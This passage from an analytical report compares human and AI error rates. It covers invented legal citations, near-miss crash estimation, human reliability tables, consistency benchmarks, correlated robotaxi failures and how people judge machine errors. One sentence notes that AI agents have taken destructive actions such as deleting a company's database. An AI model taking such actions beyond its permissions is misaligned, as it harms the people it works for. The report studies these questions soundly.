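An audit should draw its sample at random from filings made before December 2022. Liu and colleagues chose appeal briefs because they expected high-quality citations, so their sample probably understates how often people make errors in trial courts. The sample should also include people who represent themselves, since they account for many of the AI cases, and auditors should compare them with similar filers today. Cost is an obstacle because the US federal courts charge by the page for electronic records.

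Auditors would then have to look up every citation in Westlaw or Lexis as well as in free databases. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of the sound citations that were missing from CourtListener, a free database, and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. Two legally trained reviewers should examine any citations that the auditors can't find, without knowing when the document was filed. They would need written rules for telling an invented case from a typo, an unpublished opinion or an error copied from another brief.

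Auditors also have to measure how many invented citations they miss. They can plant some in the old briefs and count how many the process catches. Liu and colleagues did this for their test, and GPT-5 did well at finding the nonexistent cases. But the team had placed those cases in law report series that don't exist either, which makes them easier to spot than a plausible name in a real series. The planted citations should resemble what a desperate or careless person would write. Reviewers should also check a random sample of unflagged citations, because the software may accept an invented case name attached to a real volume and page number.

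The audit would be manageable. The old appeal briefs averaged about 87 distinct citations, so 1,200 similar briefs would contain roughly 100,000. If 10% were missing from the free database, reviewers would have to look up about 10,000. At the pace of Xu and colleagues' team, 16 people would need about four months, though legal citations should be quicker to check because they give a volume and page. If lawyers invented one case in 10,000, the auditors would find about ten, enough to place the rate between roughly one in 5,000 and one in 20,000. If they found none, the upper bound would be about one in 33,000 citations. Because lawyers who invent one case may well invent several, the auditors should also report the upper bound for the share of briefs containing an invented case, which would be one in 400.

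## Can near misses, reliability tables or experiments replace direct counts?

An audit of old filings counts invented cases directly. When an error is too rare for that, or leaves no record, researchers have to infer its rate from something they can observe. Traffic engineers study near misses, nuclear safety analysts combine error probabilities from published tables, and psychologists give volunteers simple tasks and count their mistakes. Some of these estimates have matched real outcomes well, but mostly for fairly common errors.

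### Estimating crashes from near misses

Cars come close to each other far more often than they collide. An analyst can use extreme value theory to estimate the chance of a collision from a record of close encounters, even if the record contains no collisions. Hydrologists use the same theory to estimate how often very large floods occur.

The analyst first chooses a measure of closeness. A common one is time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would touch if both kept their speed and direction. For each encounter, the analyst notes the lowest value the vehicles reached, and then keeps only the encounters below a threshold, such as one second. If the threshold is strict enough, the amounts by which these encounters fall below it should approximately follow a known curve, the generalized Pareto distribution. The analyst fits the curve to the data and extends it to a time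 to collision of zero, which means contact. The chance that an encounter below a threshold of c seconds ends in contact is

R = (1 + ξc/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ describes how far below the threshold the encounters typically go, and the shape ξ describes how quickly they become rarer as they get more extreme. If the bracket is zero or negative, R is zero.

Suppose cameras at a junction record 500 encounters below one second in a month, and the best fit has σ = 0.3 and ξ = −0.2. Each encounter then has a (1 − 0.2/0.3)^5, or one in 243, chance of contact, so we expect about two collisions a month. The table shows how much this made-up estimate depends on the shape parameter ξ, which the analyst has to judge from the few closest encounters.

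| Fitted shape ξ | Chance of contact per close encounter | Expected collisions in 500 close encounters |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 1 in 58 | 8.7 |
| −0.20 | 1 in 243 | 2.1 |
| −0.25 | 1 in 1,296 | 0.4 |
| −0.30 | 0 | 0 |

According to *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018), the method requires no accident data, but it assumes that behaviour is smooth enough to extrapolate to levels nobody has observed. Drivers might react differently in the last half second, for example by swerving, and the curve fitted to milder encounters would then give the wrong rate of contact.

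In an early study, *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, Songchitruksa and Tarko applied the method to right-angle collisions at junctions with traffic lights and found a promising relationship between their estimates and past crashes.

Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, compared crash predictions based on near misses with police records for five junctions in Leeds. They simulated the near misses instead of filming them because planners want to assess a junction before anyone builds it. A machine learning model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic controlled virtual cars at each junction for one morning rush hour, and the team repeated this five times. Police had recorded between one and eight crashes per junction over three years.

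When the team fitted a separate curve to each simulated hour and averaged the predictions, the predictions for all five junctions fell within the 95% confidence intervals for the actual crash rates. When they pooled the five hours before fitting, only three did. At one junction, the pooled curve ended before it reached contact, so it predicted no crashes, although police had recorded two.

The match in all five cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because the intervals are so wide that a guess of 1.5 crashes a year at every junction would also have fallen within all of them. The team also scaled up a rush hour to all 8,760 hours of the year, which should make the predictions too high, but their published formula seems to leave out the number of close encounters per hour, which should make them too low. These problems may partly cancel out, so the agreement with police records could be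 partly luck.

Liu and colleagues also counted the simulated cars' actual crashes. Scaled up to a year, the counts were zero at three junctions, 1,752 at another and 47,304 at the last, where the police figure was 2.67 a year. The model had learned from data with many near misses but hardly any crashes. It could apparently imitate how people get into and out of dangerous situations, but not how often they fail to get out. Using a model trained on human behaviour as a stand-in for people would present the same difficulty with other rare errors.

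### Fixed ratios and errors without near misses

An older shortcut is to estimate the number of serious events by multiplying the number of minor ones by a fixed ratio. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. If this ratio held everywhere, a factory could estimate its rate of major injuries by counting accidents without injury.

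The driving recordings suggest that a ratio of near misses to accidents from one study can be badly wrong for another. The 100-Car Study had about nine near-crashes for every crash, while the larger SHRP 2 study had about 3.5. Applying the first ratio to SHRP 2's 7,000 near-crashes would predict about 750 crashes, but analysts found about 2,000. Part of the difference may come from how each study defined a crash, which is also a reason not to apply one study's ratio to another.

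Ratios also depend on the kind of accident, since a fall from a roof is more likely to injure a worker than a slip on a wet floor. Songchitruksa, in *Innovative non-crash-based safety estimation*, criticises traditional near-miss methods for assuming that the risk is constant across locations. Near misses are still informative, as *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety* reports a significant relationship between counts of near misses and crashes. But the conversion rate has to be measured for each setting, and a rate measured for human drivers may not hold for robotaxis, which could have many light contacts and few serious crashes.

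Both approaches also require an error that people can approach by degrees. A driver can miss another car by two seconds or by a tenth of a second. But when a lawyer cites 10,000 real cases, none of those citations is closer than the others to being an invented case. Lawyers mistype volume numbers and invent cases for different reasons, so an analyst who treated typos as near misses could not use their distribution to estimate the rate of inventions.

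Passing a stopped school bus falls in between. Some drivers notice the stop arm late and brake hard, and the distances at which they stop could help predict how often others stop too late. But this method would miss drivers who don't know the law or are in a hurry, because they never try to stop. Near misses would be more useful for estimating how often an illegal pass ends in a collision with a child. The 31 passes by Waymo cars in Austin and Atlanta give only a weak upper bound on that rate, but video showing how close each car came to a child would add information.

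### Looking up human error in a table

To assess the safety of a power station, nuclear engineers have long had to estimate how likely operators are to make errors that hardly anyone has made, such as failing to close a particular valve in an emergency that may never have happened. Human reliability analysis derives these probabilities from the error rates of simpler or more general tasks.

Bell and Holroyd (2009), in *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, examined 35 of these methods for Britain's safety regulator. One of the earliest is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Alan Swain and a colleague set out in a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The analyst breaks a task into small steps, looks up an error probability for each step, and adjusts it for conditions such as stress or badly designed equipment. The analyst then draws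 a tree of the ways the steps can succeed or fail and adds up the probabilities of the branches that end in failure.

Suppose a task has three steps, each with an error probability of 0.003, and any error ruins the result. The probability of a ruined result is about 0.009. If a colleague checks the work and misses one error in 100, and the two people fail independently, that probability falls to 0.00009. THERP also has rules for people who do not fail independently. Under its rule for high dependence, the colleague's probability of missing the error is (1 + 0.01)/2, or about one half, so the probability of a ruined result is about 0.0045. That is about 50 times the figure for independent failures, and the difference comes from the analyst's judgement of how alike the two people are.

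HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, is quicker to use. J. C. Williams proposed it in 1985, when he worked for Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board. The analyst assigns the whole task to one of nine general types, each with a nominal error probability, and then picks from 38 conditions that make errors more likely. Each condition has a maximum multiplier, and the analyst judges what share of its full effect applies:

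error probability = nominal probability × ((multiplier − 1) × share + 1)

If several conditions apply, the analyst multiplies by a bracket of this kind for each one.

For a completely familiar, well-practised task that someone performs several times an hour, the nominal probability is 0.0004, or one error in 2,500 attempts. A shortage of time can multiply this by up to 11. If the person is only slightly rushed, the analyst might apply one tenth of the effect:

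0.0004 × ((11 − 1) × 0.1 + 1) = 0.0008

This is one error in 1,250 attempts. If the analyst applied the full effect, the result would be 0.0044, or one in 227.

The HEART estimate is close to a measured rate. At the four hospitals in the retract-and-reorder study, clinicians placed about 58 in 100,000 electronic orders for the wrong patient, a rate of 0.00058. But clinicians place orders all day, so an analyst could just as reasonably have classified ordering as a routine, rapid task requiring little skill. The nominal probability for such a task is 0.02, about 34 times the measured rate.

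Bell and Holroyd warn that two assessors could calculate very different probabilities for the same task, and that an analyst may count some conditions twice because they are already implicit in the task descriptions. In HEART's full description of the 0.0004 task, the person has time to correct errors, which is hard to reconcile with the worked example's penalty for lack of time.

At the other end of the scale, the multipliers can produce probabilities above 1, which are impossible. HPOG, an oil and gas industry group, gives an average failure probability of 0.16 for complex tasks that require a high level of comprehension and skill. Multiplying by 11 for time pressure gives 1.76, which analysts treat as certain failure.

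### Where the numbers came from and how low they go

Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, looked for evidence to support HEART's multipliers. They assessed some 25,000 papers and other sources, and found 180 that counted errors, had at least ten participants per condition and used people representative of the working population. They collected the results for each condition and used their judgement to choose a plausible worst case.

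Williams and Bell kept 32 of the 38 original multipliers, in some cases because they had found nothing new to contradict them. There is very little evidence for some conditions. Two studies had originally informed the multiplier for having an unnecessary extra person on a team, and the review added only one, in which learner drivers were 1.29 times as likely to fail their test when another candidate was in the car. Williams was also reviewing his own method, although he and Bell did revise the other six multipliers and add two conditions.

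The multipliers may be more useful than the nominal probabilities when a baseline is missing, because they can help to estimate the error rate under one set of conditions from a known rate under another. Bell and Williams estimate that people are about 2.4 times as likely to make an error at three in the morning as at four in the afternoon. With the full multiplier of 11 for time pressure, a lawyer rushing to finish a brief at three in the morning might make about 26 times as many errors as the same lawyer on an unhurried afternoon. If the multipliers apply to inventing cases at all, an audit of carefully prepared appeal briefs could understate the rate in hurried filings by that much.

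Reliability tables may not apply to invented sources. None of HEART's task types or conditions describes inventing a source, and Bell and Holroyd report that critics fault the older methods for neglecting errors of commission, in which someone does something wrong instead of leaving out a step. Inventing a case is an error of this kind. An analyst could assign "cite a case" to a general task type, but the resulting probability would cover every way of getting a citation wrong, and most such errors are probably typos.

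The lowest rates in the tables are also well above those that matter most here. HEART's lowest nominal probability is 0.00002, or one in 50,000, and it applies to people who respond to a command with the help of an automated system. The published rate of wrong-site surgery, one in 112,994 operations, is less than half that. The evidence behind the task types is also weakest for very low and very high probabilities. If an AI system makes some error once in a million attempts, we can't use HEART to find out whether people do better.

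### Testing the estimates against real crews

Barry Kirwan and colleagues tested three of the methods in the 1990s, as Bell and Holroyd describe. Thirty assessors estimated error probabilities for 30 tasks whose true rates the researchers knew but the assessors did not. Ten assessors used THERP, ten used HEART and ten used a third method, JHEDI. The estimates correlated significantly with the true rates for all three methods, and none clearly outperformed the others. Such a correlation shows that analysts can tell error-prone tasks from safer ones, which is easier than estimating the rates accurately. The researchers considered the accuracy reasonable, but found that assessors could have used the methods more consistently.

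A larger test, reported in NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study*, used a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room in Halden, Norway. Fourteen licensed crews worked through simulated emergencies, while 13 teams of analysts predicted how often the crews would fail. The analysts did not see the crews' results, and the staff who assessed the crews did not see the predictions.

In one emergency scenario, a tube ruptured in a steam generator, and 14 crews had to work out which generator was leaking and isolate it. All of them did so in the simple version. When the instruments that would normally detect the leaking radiation also failed, seven crews did not do so in time. The analysts' predictions for a single event in these scenarios typically differed by a factor of about 100, even after the researchers excluded the highest and lowest. Many analysts were too optimistic about the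 hardest events. No method was consistently cautious or optimistic, so choosing a supposedly conservative method does not guarantee a cautious estimate.

Another emergency showed a problem with the rules for dependence. The steam generators lost their water supply, and two of the three water-level readings were faulty. Seven of ten crews started emergency cooling too late to stop the generators from drying out, some because they were too absorbed in restoring the water supply to analyse the levels. All seven still started the cooling before the reactor core would have been damaged, although most analysts had expected crews that failed once to be likely to fail again. New information had evidently helped them recover.

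These tests are much less informative about easy tasks. NRC's calculation, which combines the results with a prior, gives a range of one in 10,000 to 13% for the failure rate when there are no failures in 14 runs. Almost any prediction for an easy task falls in that range, so although the simulator can show that analysts underestimate a failure rate of 50%, it can't show whether they are right about a rate of one in 1,000.

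A follow-up study at a US power station had nine teams of analysts and four crews, with at least two teams using each of the main methods. Liao, Forester and colleagues (2014) found in *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* that predictions by teams using the same method were mostly within a factor of ten of each other. The analysts could visit the plant and interview its staff, and many knew the results of the earlier study, which may have helped. Many analysts again underestimated the hardest event, in which all four crews failed.

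All the teams agreed on which event was the easiest, but their probabilities for it varied considerably. Liao and colleagues suggest that analysts do not agree on the baseline error rate under generally good conditions. Comparisons with AI systems would most often need this rate, since they usually concern ordinary work rather than emergencies.

Better guidance and data could narrow the disagreements. According to *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, the analysts took different approaches because they lacked clear guidance. NRC has since collected human error data from the research literature for a newer group of methods called IDHEAS. But a literature review can't supply a rate for an error that nobody has measured.

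### Error rates in the laboratory

An experimenter can create opportunities for an error and count every one. Raymond Panko, a University of Hawaii researcher known for work on spreadsheet errors, has collected dozens of studies that do this for simple tasks. As a rough guide, people make errors they don't notice in about 0.5% of simple mechanical actions, such as typing, and in about 5% of more complex actions, such as writing a line of a computer program. The estimate for multiplying five-digit numbers is about 1.5%. Even the 0.5% rate is 12 times HEART's figure for a familiar, well-practised task.

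People also fail at very easy tasks. In perception experiments, participants sometimes press the wrong button for an obvious signal, perhaps because they blinked or were thinking about something else. Psychologists call these errors lapses and typically allow for a rate of up to a few percent when they analyse the results.

Such rates don't carry over directly to work outside the laboratory. At 100 decisions per mile, the figure that alyssavance used, a driver with a lapse rate of 1% would make one wrong decision every mile. Perhaps drivers do, and correct nearly all of them. Or they may concentrate better than a volunteer who has been pressing buttons for an hour and faces no penalty for mistakes. Either way, the laboratory figure would greatly overstate the rate of errors with consequences. To get closer to that rate, an experiment would have to give people a reason to avoid mistakes and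 let them notice and correct the ones they make.

Other features of experiments make people look better than they are. Participants may take more care when they know someone is watching, and they usually know roughly what to look out for. The crews at Halden entered the simulator expecting something to go wrong, whereas a crew on an ordinary night shift could reasonably expect nothing to happen.

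How often people expect to find something can greatly affect how often they miss it. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled baggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did. The pictures were no harder, but people who seldom found anything gave up sooner. Some of these misses were hasty responses that people recognised at once. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect largely disappeared when participants could correct their previous answer.

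Experiments on rare events can distort the error rate whether they show the event often or rarely. A driving simulator could show participants a stopped school bus every few minutes and quickly collect hundreds of encounters, but participants would soon be looking out for the next bus, so the results would probably understate how often people pass stopped buses. If buses appeared as rarely as they do for most drivers, each participant would have to drive for days to meet a few and would get bored, so the results may overstate the rate. Since nobody knows the size of either effect, averaging the two results would not give a reliable rate.

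Rarity also affects audits that plant false citations to measure how often reviewers miss them. If a tenth of the citations in the test are false, reviewers will probably catch a larger share of the false ones than they would in an archive where one in 10,000 is false. The test would then overstate the audit's sensitivity.

Experiments are probably most useful for putting people in the same position as an AI system. For example, researchers could ask lawyers to draft an argument with citations from memory, as a language model without a search tool has to. This would show whether people invent sources when they have to rely on memory. It would not give a base rate for legal practice, because lawyers presumably make fewer errors in real filings, where they can look cases up. No published test of destructive actions by AI agents, such as deleting a company's database, appears to include a human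 control group with the same task and permissions.

### When an easy question has to be answered correctly every time

Kelly and colleagues did collect human answers for Humanity's First Exam, their test of questions that are meant to be easy for people. Four people who had not written or reviewed a question answered it independently, with pen and paper but without a calculator or web search. Another person graded the answers. The team kept a question only if at least three of the four got it right, which left 251 of 315 questions. Further checks for ambiguity and wrong reference answers reduced these to 136. The team had also written variants of each question and kept three for each, which made 544 prompts including the originals.

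"Easy for people" therefore means that most people, though not all, get the question right. Even on the 136 questions the team kept, people gave 50 wrong answers, and the reviewer blamed none of them on unclear wording.

Kelly and colleagues held the models to a stricter standard. Each model attempted every prompt six times, and the team calculated the probability that four of the six attempts, chosen at random, would all be correct. If a model got five of six right, this probability is 5/15, or one third, although its accuracy on a single try is 83%. Multiplying the probabilities for a question and its three variants gives the chance of 16 correct answers out of 16. The table shows the results for some of the 18 models.

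| Who answered | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |
| People | 90.8% | not measured |

The five best models averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. Small differences between models on a single try became large ones when all 16 answers had to be correct. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try but by 29.4 points across all 16. Refusals accounted for 4.4 points of Opus 5.5's shortfall. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong every time, and the rest from prompts it got right only some of the time.

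Kelly and colleagues describe these as elementary tasks on which people expect perfect consistency. People did not take this stricter test, so their score on it can only be estimated as a rough range from their existing results. If people's errors were independent and the variants were as hard as the original questions, a person's chance of giving 16 correct answers would be 0.908^16, or about 21%. Only one of the 18 models scored lower. If instead a person who answered a question correctly once would answer every version of it correctly every time, the human score would be about 91%, and only GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher.

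Claude Opus 5.5 was about as accurate as people on a single try, and its score of 63% falls between these extremes. People might score higher if most of their errors came from misunderstanding particular questions, because the same few questions would then account for most failures. They might score lower if their errors were mostly slips of attention, which could happen on any question. One of the slips that Kelly and colleagues describe, adding or leaving out a letter when listing the capitals in a sentence, is a slip of attention.

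Measuring human consistency would not take much work. The median time for a question was about a minute, so one person could answer all 544 prompts in roughly nine hours, spread over several weeks to make earlier answers harder to remember. Repeating each prompt four times would take about 36 hours per person, and boredom would become a problem again. A single round with a few dozen people would be enough to show whether someone who fails one version of a question tends to fail the others.

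## What goes wrong when people are assumed to err as often as the machine?

People make mistakes too, as defenders of an AI system often reply when it makes a strange error, but this doesn't show that the system is no worse than the people it would replace. If nobody has measured how often people make that error, the conclusion depends on the parity assumption, which treats people and the system as equally prone to it. Assuming that people never make the error is just as easy and can do as much damage.

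### Four premises

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has gone slightly further than claiming parity, saying he suspects that AI models "probably hallucinate less than humans", though in more surprising ways (Business Today, *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now*, 2025). He defined a hallucination as confidently saying something wrong, and cited tests in which Claude models answered factual questions more accurately than people. By that definition, anyone who confidently names the wrong capital of Australia has hallucinated. The tests give little idea of how often lawyers cite non-existent cases, and Anthropic's own legal team had recently apologised for a false citation that Claude produced in a court filing.

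To excuse a particular machine error, "people make mistakes too" needs four premises:

1. People make some errors at this task.
2. People make this type of error.
3. They make it about as often per opportunity.
4. Their errors do about as much harm.

The first premise is nearly always true, and one well-documented case is enough to establish the second. The third needs a human base rate, which is missing. In the hypothetical audit of legal citations, for example, the tool's error rate could be anything from 0.61 times the lawyers' rate upwards. Assuming parity sets this ratio at 1 without a reason.

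When no human error rate has been recorded, people sometimes assume a round number. *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) notes that developers informally quote human performance as 95% for a given task, and questions whether this is realistic. If we applied that figure to legal citations, a tool that invented one in every 100 cases it cited would seem to make this error a fifth as often as lawyers, however rarely lawyers actually invent cases.

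The fourth premise can fail even if the third is true. The same paper points out that people are good at recovering from their own mistakes. Suppose a clerk and a program each make 100 errors, and the clerk repairs 80 while the program repairs 30. The program then leaves 70 errors and the clerk leaves 20. Harm also depends on how serious each error is, whether anyone else catches it, and how many happen at once.

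### Errors hidden in a good average

People often cite a good overall record in place of evidence for the third premise. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, but in November 2026 the company recalled its entire fleet over two other kinds of error. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the 4,488 vehicles could enter closed freeway lanes and did not always stay stopped for police hand signals. California had already banned Waymo from its freeways, according to Chen (2026) in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*.

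The state's motor vehicle department said three Waymos had driven into construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the fault that led its cars into closed lanes, so these errors hardly affect the crash rate, although the next closed lane could have road workers in it. The crash rate also doesn't show whether human drivers enter closed lanes more or less often than Waymo's cars do.

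The made-up figures below show how an average can hide an error type that has become worse. Each rare error does 20 times as much harm as a common one.

| | People, per million miles | Machine, per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Common errors (1 unit of harm each) | 100 | 30 |
| Rare errors (20 units of harm each) | 1 | 10 |
| All errors | 101 | 40 |
| Total harm | 120 | 230 |

The machine makes 60% fewer errors than people but does almost twice as much harm. It would do less harm only if a rare error were less than about eight times as harmful as a common one.

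The average is good evidence about the total, but it can't show that any particular type of error is as rare as it was among people. If a machine causes far fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, it may be the better choice even if one kind of fatal crash has become more common. Critics can mislead by dividing errors too finely. If people and a machine were equally prone to each of 100 types of error, chance alone would make the machine look worse on about half of them.

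People and AI can also have similar average scores while making quite different errors. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared the most common answer of three people with the answers of AI models on questions about AI safety. The people were right on 62.5% of the questions and the AI on 65.3%. On 12.7% of all questions, the people were right and the model Sonnet was wrong. Someone who could always tell which of the two to believe would have scored about 78%. The people had their largest advantage on questions about deceptive AI systems, and the model had its largest on questions about bias and fairness. Replacing one with the other would have barely changed the score but made some kinds of error more common and others rarer.

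### Safeguards built around human mistakes

Institutions have had a long time to learn how people fail. Schneier and Sanders mention that casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long, and that hospital staff write on a limb before surgery. Rotation would not reduce the errors of a program that doesn't tire. If reviewers catch 90% of human errors and 50% of a machine's, 100 errors by each would leave 10 human errors and 50 machine errors uncorrected.

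Those percentages are invented. Unfamiliar errors can also be easier to catch. A cardiologist will notice when a scribe turns a stomach drug into the Dutch word for plant care. An invented "no chest pain" is much harder to spot, because it looks like thousands of true entries. The most dangerous machine errors may be those that look ordinary but aren't ones reviewers usually check for. For example, a senior lawyer reading a colleague's brief may examine the argument but assume that the cited cases exist.

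*Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (2026) uses the term "non-human errors" for decisions that defy common sense, such as confidently mistaking a dog for a cat, and warns that traditional evaluations often overlook them. Calling an error non-human assumes that somebody knows how rarely people make it. But the practical advice that follows is sound: developers should look for the ways their own system fails, as well as the ways people are known to fail.

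Some checks that are useful for AI systems would make little sense for people. Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a language model the same question several times in slightly different words and combining the answers. A human expert would soon refuse to do this. A manager who assumes that the model fails as people do has little reason to add such a check, because the existing ones seem sufficient.

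### A thousand failures at once

Suppose 1,000 drivers each have an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of failing on a given day. Now suppose one program drives 1,000 cars and has the same chance of failing that day, but if it fails, it fails in all of them.

| | 1,000 independent drivers | One program in 1,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 9.5% | 0.01% |
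| Chance of two or more | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Chance of 1,000 | 1 in 10^4000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The program and the people fail equally often on average, but the program's failures come together, so it has far more days without any. If the harm from each failure adds up, the expected harm is equal too. The program is worse if failures do more harm when they happen at the same time. A city can tow one stalled car in half an hour, but 1,000 cars stalled at once could block its ambulances.

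A smaller version of this happened in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped at the same time, some of them on overpasses and elevated roads, and trapped passengers for up to two hours. According to AP, police blamed a "system malfunction" and knew of no injuries. The number of yearly breakdowns per car might look normal compared with that of ordinary taxis, but 100 taxi drivers would be very unlikely to all stop in traffic at the same moment without a common cause.

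Human errors also sometimes have a common cause. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). A flood stops human drivers too. Their reactions probably vary more, with some turning back and others driving on and stalling, but their failures in a storm are not independent.

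Programmers' errors are not independent either. In 1986 Knight and Leveson had 27 people write the same missile-defence program separately, and many of the programs failed on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They ran 48 AI-written programs on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, which fits Littlewood and Strigini's point about difficult inputs.

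Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues let three programs vote, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131, and more than two thirds of the possible trios had no failures. But anyone who assumed that three programs with the average failure rate would fail independently would have expected less than one failure per million, hundreds of times fewer than occurred.

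Buying models from several companies may not make their errors independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. The study of questions about AI safety also found that two AI models' errors were more strongly correlated with each other (0.60) than with people's errors (0.41).

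Shared errors make second opinions less useful. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) points out that someone wrongly rejected by one bank's model gains little by applying to another bank whose model makes the same mistake. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had picked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. But competent human recruiters would also agree about many weak applicants, so random choice is an odd standard. A fair comparison would need to measure how often recruiters wrongly reject the same people.

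Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that using a single algorithm for all decisions makes it more likely that some people are shut out everywhere. They also warn against relying on the farming analogy, in which a single crop can fail all at once. Their doubts seem reasonable for hiring, where somebody usually gets the job whichever algorithm employers use, but less so for cars, since one stalled robotaxi doesn't give another a better chance of moving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a wider version of the problem, in which a fault in one general-purpose model spreads to the healthcare, finance and education applications that depend on it.

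### Faults that last until someone fixes them

A tired driver recovers after a night's sleep, but a software fault stays in every copy until engineers find it and install a fix. According to The Machine Record, Waymo was still developing a fix for the closed-lane fault when it announced its November recalls.

How long an error persists can also favour the machine. Suppose a fleet and a group of human drivers each have 20,000 opportunities a day to make some error, and each make it once in 10,000 opportunities, or twice a day. If engineers repair the fleet's software after 90 days, the fleet will have made 180 errors in total, while the people will make 730 over the year and continue making them the next year. The fleet loses this advantage if the repair fails, as Waymo's first one for stopped school buses apparently did, or if an update introduces a new fault.

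It also loses the advantage if nobody looks for the fault. People who assume that drivers make two errors a day too have little reason to investigate. In this example they would be right about the rate, but they would miss the chance to reduce the machine's errors to zero.

### When people are assumed never to err

The zero assumption is that people never make an error if no case of it has been recorded. It makes any machine error look like a new danger, and it can keep people in charge of tasks they do worse than the machine. In one group of residents, observers could not confirm nearly half of the examinations the residents documented. A hospital that assumed its doctors never recorded examinations they had not done might still reject an AI scribe for inventing one.

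The next table compares the two assumptions for a machine that makes 500 errors in a million opportunities. It shows how many errors someone would expect to add or remove by replacing people with the machine.

| True human errors per million | Expected change under parity | Expected change under zero | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | None | 500 more | 450 more |
| 500 | None | 500 more | None |
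| 5,000 | None | 500 more | 4,500 fewer |

If people rarely make the error, assuming they never make it is nearly right, while assuming they make it as often as the machine hides a tenfold increase. If people make it often, both assumptions hide a large improvement, and assuming they never make it also makes the machine look worse than people when it is better. Choosing this machine because of a mistaken belief that people err as often can add at most 500 errors per million, since that is all the machine makes. Keeping people because of a mistaken belief that they never err could add thousands per million. This comparison counts errors rather than harm, so it would change if the machine's errors came all at once or were harder to catch.

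The assumption that people never make a given error also tends to preserve itself. Managers who believe it don't pay anyone to look for the error, so no cases turn up and the belief seems well founded. Meanwhile, they may inspect the machine's work closely and find every error it makes.

The technology writer Om Malik complained in an April 2026 essay that we forgive human error "as if it were weather" but treat machine error as heresy. Malik lists major computer failures that began with a human lapse, including the 2021 Facebook outage, in which somebody ran a command that a colleague should have reviewed. The list shows that people cause such failures, but it doesn't show that AI systems would do better. People were running nearly all of this software, so most failures would trace back to them however careful they were. Malik also grants that a model that has learned something wrong can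 repeat it in every program it works on.

### How people judge machine errors

In *How do people react to AI failure?*, Jones-Jang and Park (2023) tested whether people judge machines more harshly than they judge humans. 541 American adults read either about a patient who died after brain surgery or about a lawsuit that the reader lost. The decision-maker was either a human or an AI. On a scale from 1 (very unfair) to 5, participants rated the human decisions 2.72 on average and the AI decisions 2.28.

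Jones-Jang and Park attribute the gap partly to a belief that machines should perform perfectly every time. In a second experiment, 599 people read that experts had given them either a 97% or a 50% chance of winning a lawsuit or getting a job. They judged people and AI about equally when the chance was 50%, but judged the AI more harshly when it was 97%. In the first experiment, however, participants thought the AI had less control over the outcome, which softened their judgement of it slightly.

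These results are weaker evidence about errors than they seem. Neither story in the first experiment described a mistake, and patients can die even after competent surgery. The human surgeon was a veteran with a Harvard degree, while the AI had no credentials, so participants had some reason to trust the surgeon more. The 97% figure described the reader's prospects, not the AI's accuracy. In the first experiment, the belief about consistency accounted for only 0.10 of the 0.44-point gap.

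Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, describe earlier findings that people judge an algorithm's error more harshly than an identical human one. In two studies with 1,199 people, they examined how far this depends on whether a human or an algorithm conventionally makes the decision. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), however, found no consistent difference in how computer science students reacted to mistakes by tutors they believed to be human or AI, although the students reported only five mistakes for each kind of tutor.

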